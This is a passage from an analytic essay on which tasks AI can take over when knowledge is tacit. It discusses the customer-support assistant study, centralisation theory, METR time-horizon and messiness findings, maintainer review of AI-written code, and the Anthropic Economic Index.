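Weaker agents should also start to write like stronger ones. The researchers used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled agents' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among those with the assistant and stayed level among those without it. For comparison, an agent's own writing scored about 0.67 from one month to the next. Low-skilled agents changed their writing more than top agents did, so the increase probably came mostly from weaker agents writing more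 like stronger ones. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics that customers raise can also change.

Software failures provided a more direct test. When the assistant crashed, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. They were hardly any faster if the crash came a month after they started using it, but clearly faster after three months. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning. This looks like learning, although crashes were rare and the researchers could measure only how long those chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problems.

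The last test compares common and rare problems. Chats became about 10% shorter for the two most common topics, which make up half of all conversations, 14% shorter for moderately rare topics, and 11% shorter for the rarest. Even a novice can reset a password without help, and the system has few examples of very rare problems to learn from. Among equally common topics, agents gained most on those they had seldom handled themselves. So the assistant helped most with problems for which it had many more examples to learn from than the agent did.

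None of these tests fully separates unwritten skill from written knowledge that the assistant found faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves suggest that links to technical documents may have been especially useful for less common problems. The assistant also made agents' English more like that of native speakers, particularly among those in the Philippines.

Customers' behaviour is the best sign that the system passed on something harder to write down. The tone of their messages improved by half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager, which had come up in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Even here, the engineers had decided in advance that the system should favour empathy.

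### Which conditions the result affects

The study suggests that a machine can do part of a task even when no one can write down how to do it. No engineer told the system when to ask another question or how to reassure a customer, yet it made useful suggestions. This is direct workplace evidence that Polanyi's paradox limits automation less than it once did.

The study is consistent with the case for checkability, because the training depended on recorded outcomes. Without them, the system could have imitated the average agent, but the engineers could not have marked which conversations were worth imitating. Agents could also judge a suggestion quickly before sending it. The job was fairly self-contained and separable too, so the study cannot show how well the same method would work in jobs that lack these qualities.

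The study also cannot show that the system could have done the job alone. Agents followed only 38% of its suggestions on average, and it normally made none for 30 to 40% of chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the firm could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, but they have no data on how the assistant affected hiring or pay. The assistant was based on GPT-3, which is very old by now, so the 15% productivity gain is a poor guide to what today's systems would add. But if a model that limited could learn some of this unwritten knowledge from examples, current ones can presumably learn more.

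### Moving knowledge to headquarters

If software can hold what a good employee knows, her employer may no longer need to leave decisions to her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a theory on this possibility. They start from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning cannot work well because much of the knowledge it needs is local, short-lived or hard to express. For the same reason, a café chain might leave decisions to the manager of each café.

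They argue that AI makes more of this knowledge transferable in three ways. It makes written records easier to use, for instance by digitising paper archives. It picks up unwritten skill from traces of people's work, as in customer support. It also finds patterns that no person knew, such as signs of fraud among millions of payments. Hayek's shopkeeper knew his customers better than a distant executive could, but Walmart's head office can now learn what its customers like from sales data.

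In their model, a headquarters and two café managers each choose how much effort to invest in the business. How much they invest depends partly on what they could earn if they failed to agree on how to share the profits. Each café's physical assets, such as ovens, are worthless without its local knowledge, and vice versa.

Suppose first that the manager cannot pass her knowledge on to anyone else. If headquarters owns the ovens, she has nothing to fall back on in a dispute, so she puts less effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. Owning the ovens gives headquarters no extra incentive, because they are useless to it without her. The business therefore does best if she owns them.

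If the knowledge can move, headquarters can own the ovens and the knowledge together. Let λ be the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when one owner coordinates both cafés, and α the share of her effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive to invest is proportional to

- λ/6 if headquarters owns everything
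- 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own their cafés.

The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could join. Multiplying both expressions by six shows that managers invest more under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always invests more when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make centralisation the better choice. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make effort at least 60% more valuable.

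A headquarters that has the knowledge must also be able to process it. With *N* cafés, of which it can handle only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α · (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI both to raise *K* and to make knowledge transferable, so they predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

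Their evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough and which cookies to bake. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases fit the prediction, but they mostly involve sales records and older computing. They show that firms centralise decisions when information can be transferred, but they don't show that AI has made it possible to transfer unwritten knowledge.

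Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge may still be hard to codify. People are better at reading faces, at work that needs a sense of touch, and at rare cases with few examples. In their conference slides, they answer this objection with "Yes – but fights the premise of the workshop!" The workshop's premise was AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. Their prediction is therefore about what would follow from such AI, and it is little help in judging which knowledge will remain hard to transfer until such AI exists.

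Even if knowledge moves easily, it may not move towards the centre. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow the franchise manual. An AI system that had absorbed headquarters' skills could let a café owner do without the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model allows for this, though they still expect centralisation where coordination matters a great deal.

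### What may not transfer

Hayek's followers doubt that this knowledge can be transferred at all. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) distinguishes information, which a machine can collect, from knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular situation. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but could not list what she noticed.

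People's inability to list the cues they use is a weak argument against automation by itself, since the best support agents could not have listed theirs either. The Cosmos essay concedes that self-driving cars have overcome a similar difficulty. Its better argument is that people must first decide what to record. A bank might keep the transcript and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake or the pauses, and no system can learn from what was not recorded. This hardly mattered in customer support, because agents and customers communicated entirely in typed text.

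The bookkeeper's disputed bill involves a different kind of knowledge from an agent's way of calming customers. The agent has a skill, which she uses in thousands of chats and which a system can learn from many examples. The bookkeeper knows that the supplier did a favour during a shortage, and could state this fact in one sentence, but it happened once and nobody wrote it down. Polanyi was mainly concerned with skills, while Hayek wrote about "the particular circumstances of time and place". Learning from examples helps a great deal with skills but very little with facts of this kind, which the firm has to collect as they arise.

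Collecting unwritten knowledge takes work. In *Context Engineering*, cpwalker, who builds legal AI systems, objects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat codification as effortless, complete and permanent. A start-up might, for example, accept risky contract terms for three years in order to grow. A model that learned from those contracts would treat the terms as the company's normal standards, unless a lawyer who was there explained why the company had agreed to them. Her judgement about which records to trust is also unwritten. In customer support, recorded outcomes automated much of this sorting, which is another reason checkability matters so much.

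cpwalker takes seriously the possibility that experts could train their judgement directly into models, but replies that such knowledge stays frozen at the moment of training while a firm's circumstances keep changing. That is a weaker objection if the firm can cheaply give the model fresh notes. It then comes down to what the notes cost, and nobody in this debate has measured that.

Some Hayekians, such as Boettke and Giguère (2026) in *Markets and Machines*, make the broader argument that AI cannot replace the process by which markets discover new information. The Cosmos essay illustrates this with the Walkman, which Sony launched although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Thinking Machines, an AI company, agrees in part. In a passage from the *Wall Street Journal* that DBx (2026) quotes on an economics blog, it compares gathering knowledge for a centralised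 intelligence to central planning. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could plan an economy, but they matter less for whether a machine can take over a particular task, which seldom requires anyone to discover what buyers across a whole market want.

### Knowledge that can be copied, and knowledge that wears out

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), Ide and Talamas model AI as doing work that depends on non-codifiable knowledge, much as a person does. This avoids the question of whether AI makes such knowledge codifiable. AI differs from a person in scale. An experienced lawyer's knowledge is scarce because she can use it only during her working hours, whereas the same algorithm can run on every available computer at once.

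The limit on AI in the model is the supply of computing power, which has a market price. This resembles the task model's cost comparison more than the encapsulation claim. The computing-power model fits customer support fairly well, since the assistant spread the best agents' habits to hundreds of others at once without taking up the best agents' time. But the model assumes that the AI already has the relevant knowledge, so it doesn't explain how a firm would supply unrecorded facts.

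Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, treat codification as an investment instead. In their model, people build up a stock of codified knowledge by testing AI systems, writing standards for good output and handling exceptions. The stock makes the whole economy more productive, but part of it becomes obsolete every year:

next year's stock = (1 − δ) · this year's stock + η · labour spent on codifying

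Here δ is the share that becomes obsolete and η is how much a unit of labour adds. Knowledge can go out of date because the AI system changes, because customers bring new kinds of problems, or because the firm changes its own standards. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into codifying is

s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − c)(r + δ))

where γ is the percentage by which productivity rises when the stock grows by 1%, *c* is capital's share of income and *r* is the interest rate. With γ at 0.05, δ at 0.15, *c* at 0.36 and *r* at 0.04, the share is 5.8%. If only 2% of the stock became obsolete each year, it would be 2.5%. It reaches zero only if nothing becomes obsolete, and this is why Ansari and colleagues say that there is no last mile after which the work is finished.

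Their estimate of 5 to 7% comes from values drawn at random from ranges they considered reasonable; they did not estimate γ or δ from data. They also mention having data from their own labour platform, so they may have a commercial interest in lasting demand for this work. The main result depends on the assumption that only people can add to the stock. If AI systems could test other systems and update the standards, the stock could still decay every year without requiring human labour to replenish it.

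The idea of a stock that needs upkeep is more convincing than the number. Under this theory, a task stays encapsulated only as long as somebody keeps its specification and records up to date. Tasks in stable surroundings should then be cheaper to automate than equally codified tasks in changing ones. This agrees with the criterion in Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's 2017 list that a pattern should not change quickly.

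The customer-support study shows little sign of decay, but it covered a fairly stable product over a short period. Agents who got a later version of the assistant gained about as much in their first month as those who got an earlier one. A slower problem may come from the best agents, who supply the examples. They followed more and more suggestions over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop writing better replies than the assistant's, later versions will have less to learn from them. Their bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour and problems solved, and paid nothing extra for new solutions that the system could pass on to other agents.

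## Testing AI systems on clearly specified and on messy work

The customer-support study could not show what the assistant would have done by itself. Other researchers have given AI systems tasks to do alone and judged the results much as they would judge a person's. If the encapsulation claim is right, AI should do better on tasks that meet the four conditions than on equally long tasks that do not.

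### Measuring difficulty in human time

The best-known tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Every task came with instructions and any files it needed, and a program scored the result.

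To put such different tasks on one scale, Kwa and colleagues had skilled professionals do most of them and recorded how long the successful attempts took. They then fitted a curve for each AI system:

chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. METR calls *h* the system's *time horizon*.

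The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, which would put o3's at roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

These figures are now out of date, and METR has had trouble measuring newer models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR (2026) had just enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,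 allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

How long a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain which of these tasks it could do.

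### The messiness score

Kwa and colleagues suspected that part of the answer was how messy a task is. They listed 16 features that make real work harder than a typical test and scored each task by how many it had. Several of these features mean that a task fails one of the conditions for encapsulation, although the matching below is an interpretation and not METR's own.

| Condition | Features that add to the messiness score |
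|---|---|
| Specified | The instructions leave out part of how the result will be scored; the result must also serve a purpose that nobody has spelled out |
| Self-contained | The worker has to find information that she could not have known beforehand |
| Checkable | The worker has no ready way to check her answer; the scoring is not fully automatic |
| Separable, loosely | The work needs coordination with others in real time |
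| None | Mistakes are irreversible; a resource is limited; an opponent exploits errors |

For each extra point, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. This large effect supports the claim, but the researchers chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which makes a negative result more likely. The total score also combines checkability with features such as irreversible mistakes, so it can't be used to tell which condition matters most.

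The records of individual attempts are more informative about checkability. When the systems had no test to run and no answer to compare their solution with, they often could not tell whether it was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required them to work out a hidden mathematical function when every probe of it was costly. The systems were also poor at looking for information. In one task they guessed how a piece of software worked and opened the available documentation only after an error.

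METR also tested AI models on a few real jobs from its own codebase that were not self-contained. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the staff who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took the staff about five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. Three AI models failed at it in about 30 attempts. The contractors' times predicted the models' success fairly well, while the staff's times did not. In this respect the models resembled a capable newcomer who lacks knowledge that the staff have but left out of the task description. METR had only a handful of these jobs, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

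A task that is messier for people may not be harder for an AI system. In one task the worker had to find a fact in a folder of reports. When the researchers replaced the file names with meaningless ones and gave a vaguer instruction, people needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. The original instruction mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, failed to find them and guessed. In the messier version, it searched more widely.

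Between January 2023 and May 2025, AI's success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points among both the more and the less messy tasks, so the gap between them stayed about the same. At that rate, roughly 17 percentage points a year, half a year of progress raised success by about as much as one extra point of messiness lowered it. This suggests that messiness delays AI's success without preventing it, at least on the tasks in the suite. But those tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

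### Passing a test and satisfying a reviewer

Automatic tests of software usually run it and compare its output with the expected output, but the people who will maintain the software require more than correct output. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 jobs from large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Even the four that had passed the tests needed about 26 minutes of further work each, on jobs that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also lacked proper documentation.

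METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR scored AI systems relative to that rate. A system with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

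After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. They would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The gap may have been growing, since the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. But this difference was only marginally significant, and it mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. METR stresses that the AI had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and try again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults in style. The newest model in the comparison was from 2025.

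These results show that a task can look more encapsulated than it is. "Make the tests pass" is specified and easy to check, but the project's maintainers wanted code they would be happy to keep for years, and the tests covered only part of that. This gap also makes it less surprising that, in an earlier METR experiment, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out in November 2026 and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but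 models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. So the gap remained in late 2026, even though the best models had improved enormously since the 2025 study.

### Ordinary tasks, written out in full

Most work is not software and has no program to score its results. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the tests of text-based work that Thompson cites on the cost of checking. They started with the US Labor Department's list of tasks and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. A newer model turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words, and 41 models released between 2023 and 2025 wrote responses.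 People with experience of the occupation then graded the responses from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without changes.

The current version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 grades. Across all models, 60% of responses were at least minimally sufficient, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

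Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether AI improves in "crashing waves" or a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI nearly always fails at a set of tasks and then, a model or two later, nearly always succeeds. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at everything. Which one happens depends on how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a small improvement moves some tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success, whereas if it falls gradually, the same improvement raises the success rate a little on all tasks.

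| | Kwa and colleagues | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170, mostly software | 6,648, from nearly all kinds of occupation |
| Judge | A program | Experienced workers |
| Change in log-odds of success when a task is ten times as long | −1.08 | −0.27 |
| Success on the longer task, starting from 60% | 34% | 53% |

For ordinary text tasks the curve was much flatter, and newer models gained about equally on short and long tasks. In mid-2024, frontier models succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and by the autumn of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. The first version of the study by Mertens and colleagues had fewer than a third as many grades and gave a slope of −0.31, so the main result has held up as the sample has grown.

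Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's figure of seven months. The shorter doubling time does not by itself mean that the models improved faster. Success rates in the study fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a gain of about 2 percentage points lets a model reach its old rate on tasks twice as long. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that trend continued, AI would do 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

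The two studies most likely disagree because they test different kinds of work. A long program can fail because of one mistake anywhere in it, whereas a longer memo often just needs more of the same kind of writing, and one weak paragraph need not make a manager reject it. METR's suite includes some very short tasks, but Mertens and colleagues found almost the same steep slope without them. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could flatten the curve, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole difference.

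The most important detail for the encapsulation claim is that each scenario had to contain all the information needed to answer it. A scenario about settling the bookkeeper's disputed bill would have to mention the supplier's past favour, which in real life is the hard part to hand over. The study therefore measures how well AI does after somebody has made the task self-contained, and provides little evidence of how it would do otherwise. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people or on opening and editing files.

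With that help, AI often succeeded even at work without a clear right answer. The success rate was 62% in community and social service and 56% in computing and mathematics. This counts against a simple version of Karpathy's view that AI advances mainly where a machine can score the result. But the computing tasks were longer on average, and a faulty program is easier to catch than an unhelpful letter to a client, which may look acceptable until the client reads it. Law had the lowest success rate, at 50%.

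### One person's job

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval also uses realistic work. It compares finished pieces of work by AI and by human experts across 44 American occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by early 2026. Yet the effects on the economy were still small. Firms' slow adoption of new tools may explain some of this, but the article suggests that the benchmark's tasks may also have been too tidy, and it describes an attempt to give AI three pieces of real work instead.

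| Task | Result in early 2026 | Writer's date for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | It ran, but gave wrong predictions and lacked features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from data supplied | Readable, but with so many small faults that rewriting it seemed easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | Copied the main text to one site, but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

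The second task fits the encapsulation claim. The files contained the data but not the writer's preferences. The writer knew what a good article looked like but had trouble putting it into words, and about forty comments over two rounds did not fully convey it.

The third task does not fit it at all. Copying an article is dull, completely specified and easy to check, and everything needed is on the screen. AI still did worst at this task, because it involved clicking through websites designed for people. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons for this kind of visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. An AI system that lacks one basic skill can therefore fail at a task even when the task is well encapsulated.

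This sort of obstacle can disappear quickly. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about twice as long per task. The copying task may well be routine by now. There is less reason to think the article is, because a better model would still have to find out what this particular writer wanted. One person's three tasks are thin evidence, but they were real work, and the person judging the results would have had to use them.

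### Theorems that a computer can check

Proving a mathematical statement written in a formal language meets all four conditions about as fully as any task can. The statement specifies exactly what must be proved. The definitions and earlier theorems it depends on are in a library, a computer can check every step of the proof, and nobody's work gets worse if a machine supplies the proof.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

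Mechanical checking clearly mattered here, because nobody could have read 17 million lines and mathematicians would otherwise have had little reason to trust them. A checker can also score practice attempts, which probably helps explain why AI reached this level in mathematics before it could design a test that METR's researchers found useful.

But the proof is a poor example of machines taking over the easy, routine part of a job. The best mathematicians had failed at this task for more than a century and a half, while any experienced bookkeeper can phone a supplier about a bill. How well encapsulated a task is differs from how hard it is for people, though the word "encapsulated" can lead readers to confuse the two.

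Encapsulation also does not explain when the conjecture was proved. The conjecture was stated just as precisely in 2020, when no machine could have come close to proving it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within about six months. Most of the other 68 are presumably just as well specified, and a proof of any of them would be just as easy to check. They remain open because they are harder for current systems or because nobody has yet applied enough computing power to them.

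Alpöge also contributed to the work. He describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that an approach is worth months of effort or that a theorem is worth proving.

### What a benchmark has to leave out

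Tests are an awkward way to judge the encapsulation claim because they mostly use encapsulated tasks. Researchers need tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can grade so that they can score AI systems quickly and often. Epoch AI compares relying on such tasks to searching under a streetlight, and METR describes the tasks in its own suite as "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor."

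The bias probably comes from more than the choice of tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* points out that METR's original tasks were all automatically scorable, and that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, works best on such tasks. Developers can use automatic scoring to train a system, just as researchers use it to test one, so high scores may reflect where developers could train more than how well systems perform on work in general.

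We also can't extrapolate the results linearly to much messier work, because no task in the suite was nearly as messy as, for example, a research paper with a messiness score of 12. That score is almost 9 points above the average for METR's tasks. If the success rate fell by 8 percentage points for each point of messiness, it would be about 70 percentage points lower for the paper than for the average task. That would mean almost certain failure for the models of 2025, and we couldn't infer anything useful from it about today's models.

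Human graders solve part of the problem, and the best recent tests use them, but they are expensive and it matters who they are. When METR had people grade solutions to jobs from its own code, the staff who maintained the code took 3.5 minutes per attempt and largely agreed with each other, while outside contractors took 8 minutes and agreed much less. A firm that handed such jobs to AI and let its experienced staff go would also lose the people with the context to check the work quickly and reliably.

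Even a good grader can judge only the work in front of her, and none of these tests runs long enough to show how a settlement like the bookkeeper's with the supplier turns out. An employer deciding whether to hand the call to an AI faces the same difficulty as benchmark designers, and may keep the bookkeeper on it for that reason alone, even if the AI would have done just as well.

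## Usage records and worker surveys: which tasks are handed over

Outside a test, people decide which work to give an AI system, and the companies that run these systems record those choices. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published summaries of its records as the Anthropic Economic Index. If the encapsulation claim is right, people should be handing over tasks when it is easy to specify the work, supply the information needed and check the result, and staying closely involved in the rest.

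Anthropic sells Claude, the model in question, so it gains if readers conclude that Claude is useful. It releases figures for each task so that others can analyse them, but it does not release the conversations.

### How the index sorts conversations

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) took a million conversations from the consumer version of Claude and had Claude match each one to the closest of nearly 20,000 tasks in the O*NET database. The list was too long to search at once, so Claude worked down a tree from broad groups of tasks to narrow ones. To protect privacy, the researchers counted a task only if it came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

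Claude also sorts the conversations into five patterns, based on how the person and the model share the work. Anthropic groups these patterns under two labels.

| Pattern | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Asking for a document in a certain format, with little discussion | Automative |
| Feedback loop | Pasting in a program's error messages until it runs | Automative |
| Task iteration | Drafting a marketing strategy together and asking for changes | Augmentative |
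| Learning | Asking how neural networks work | Augmentative |
| Validation | Asking Claude to check a database query the user wrote | Augmentative |

In the first sample, from the winter of 2024–25, 43% of conversations were automative and 57% augmentative. Computing and mathematical work made up 37% of all use. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 4%. Among physical therapists' tasks, for example, they used it for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment.

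These labels describe a conversation, so they do not measure automation in the economic sense. If someone has Claude write a birthday poem in one go, the conversation counts as automative, but probably nobody has lost any work. If someone revises a contract with Claude over ten messages, the conversation counts as augmentative, though she might otherwise have paid a lawyer. Anthropic also cannot tell who is asking, so a question about diet counts towards dietitians' tasks even if the person asking is planning dinner. Handa and colleagues point out that if users rewrite Claude's answers after they leave the chat, the true augmentative share is higher than the records suggest.

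Users doing much the same thing can also get different labels. Handa and colleagues illustrate task iteration, which is augmentative, with a user who asks Claude to add some metrics to a draft strategy. In the June 2026 release, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop, which is automative, with a user who asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version.

### The shares from 2025 to 2026

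Later releases add data on requests sent through Claude's programming interface (API), which lets firms connect their own software to the model so that nobody has to type requests into a chat window. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) published the first figures for this traffic.

| Period | Consumer app, automative | Consumer app, augmentative | API, automative |
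|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |

The first row differs slightly from the original 43% and 57% because the later releases leave room for conversations that fit neither label.

In August 2025, automative use of the consumer app overtook augmentative use for the first time. The share of conversations that were directive had risen from 27% to 39%, and Appel and colleagues suggested that better models or users' growing confidence could explain the rise. By November the share had fallen to 32%. The January release, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), mentions new product features that may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

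Some of this movement may come from changes in the model that classified the conversations, and it is hard to know how much. When Appel and colleagues had an older version of Claude classify the August conversations, the automative share came out at 45% instead of 49%. That four-point gap is as large as the whole fall between August and November, and Anthropic also changed the classifying model between those two releases. The evidence for the rise over the first eight months is stronger, since directive use grew significantly with either classifier.

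The gap between the app and the API is much larger, as the encapsulation claim would predict. A firm that writes software to send work to a model must specify the task and gather the necessary information in advance. Coding made up most of the API work, followed by office administration, while tutoring and other teaching tasks were far rarer than in the app. In November, about one request in 400 was for help with building or maintaining systems that process invoices.

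But some of the gap comes from how Anthropic collects the data. It sees each API request as a single prompt and reply, even if the request is part of a longer exchange, so it misses most of any back-and-forth. The 77% figure therefore probably overstates how often firms leave a task entirely to Claude.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March release, reports that by February 2026 augmentative use had risen slightly in the app, while automative use had fallen sharply in the API data. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become a large part of API traffic, and it splits one programming job into many small requests. The fall may reflect this change in traffic more than firms deciding to take work back from the model.

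### Supplying the context

Appel and colleagues also looked at how much information firms send with each task. Customers pay for both the text they send and the text they receive, so they have a reason to include only what the model needs. Across tasks, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output, so a task with twice the input had about 30% more output.

They treat long output as a rough sign of a complex task, and conclude that complex tasks need disproportionately more context. Access to information may therefore limit firms more than the model's abilities do. If a firm wants Claude to reorganise part of a large program, the model can read whatever it needs because all the code is in one place. If the firm wants a sales strategy for an important client, some of the information is in the customer database, but the rest is in the heads of account managers, marketers and people outside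 the firm. The firm might have to reorganise its records, or how its staff share what they know, before the model could do this well.

This is the condition that a task be self-contained, and the argument for it is persuasive, but the statistic supports it less strongly than it seems to. Input length explains only 29% of the variation in output length, so the result depends heavily on which of the two is regressed on the other. Regressing input length on output length gives a slope of about 0.77 (0.294 divided by 0.382). A task with twice the output therefore had, on average, only about 1.7 times the input, which is less than proportional. Appel and colleagues also note that some models perform worse when the input is very long. A firm that could not collect the context at all would probably never have sent the request, so the most serious cases are missing from the data.

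The price figures fit the argument better. Firms tended to use Claude most for the more expensive tasks. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 10% lower price was associated with only about 3% more use. In the task model, this suggests that computing is a small part of what it costs a firm to hand over a task, and that preparing the information and reviewing the result may matter more. It could also mean that the earliest customers were those with the most to gain, who would have paid almost any price.

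### Success on longer tasks

For the January 2026 release, Anthropic had Claude judge from each transcript whether the task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it without AI. In API traffic, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, passing 50% at 3.5 hours. METR's tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models of that period, a 50% time horizon of 2 hours. In the consumer app, the success rate fell much more slowly, and the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

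Anthropic's explanation is that a conversation breaks a long task into steps and lets the user correct mistakes along the way. This matters for the encapsulation claim because a task then need not be self-contained at the start. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a draft letter about the disputed bill. She reads it, finds it too harsh, and only then thinks to mention the supplier's old favour. She supplies context piece by piece, as she notices it is missing, which takes much less effort than writing everything down in advance. But she stays involved in the task throughout, so this is complementary use.

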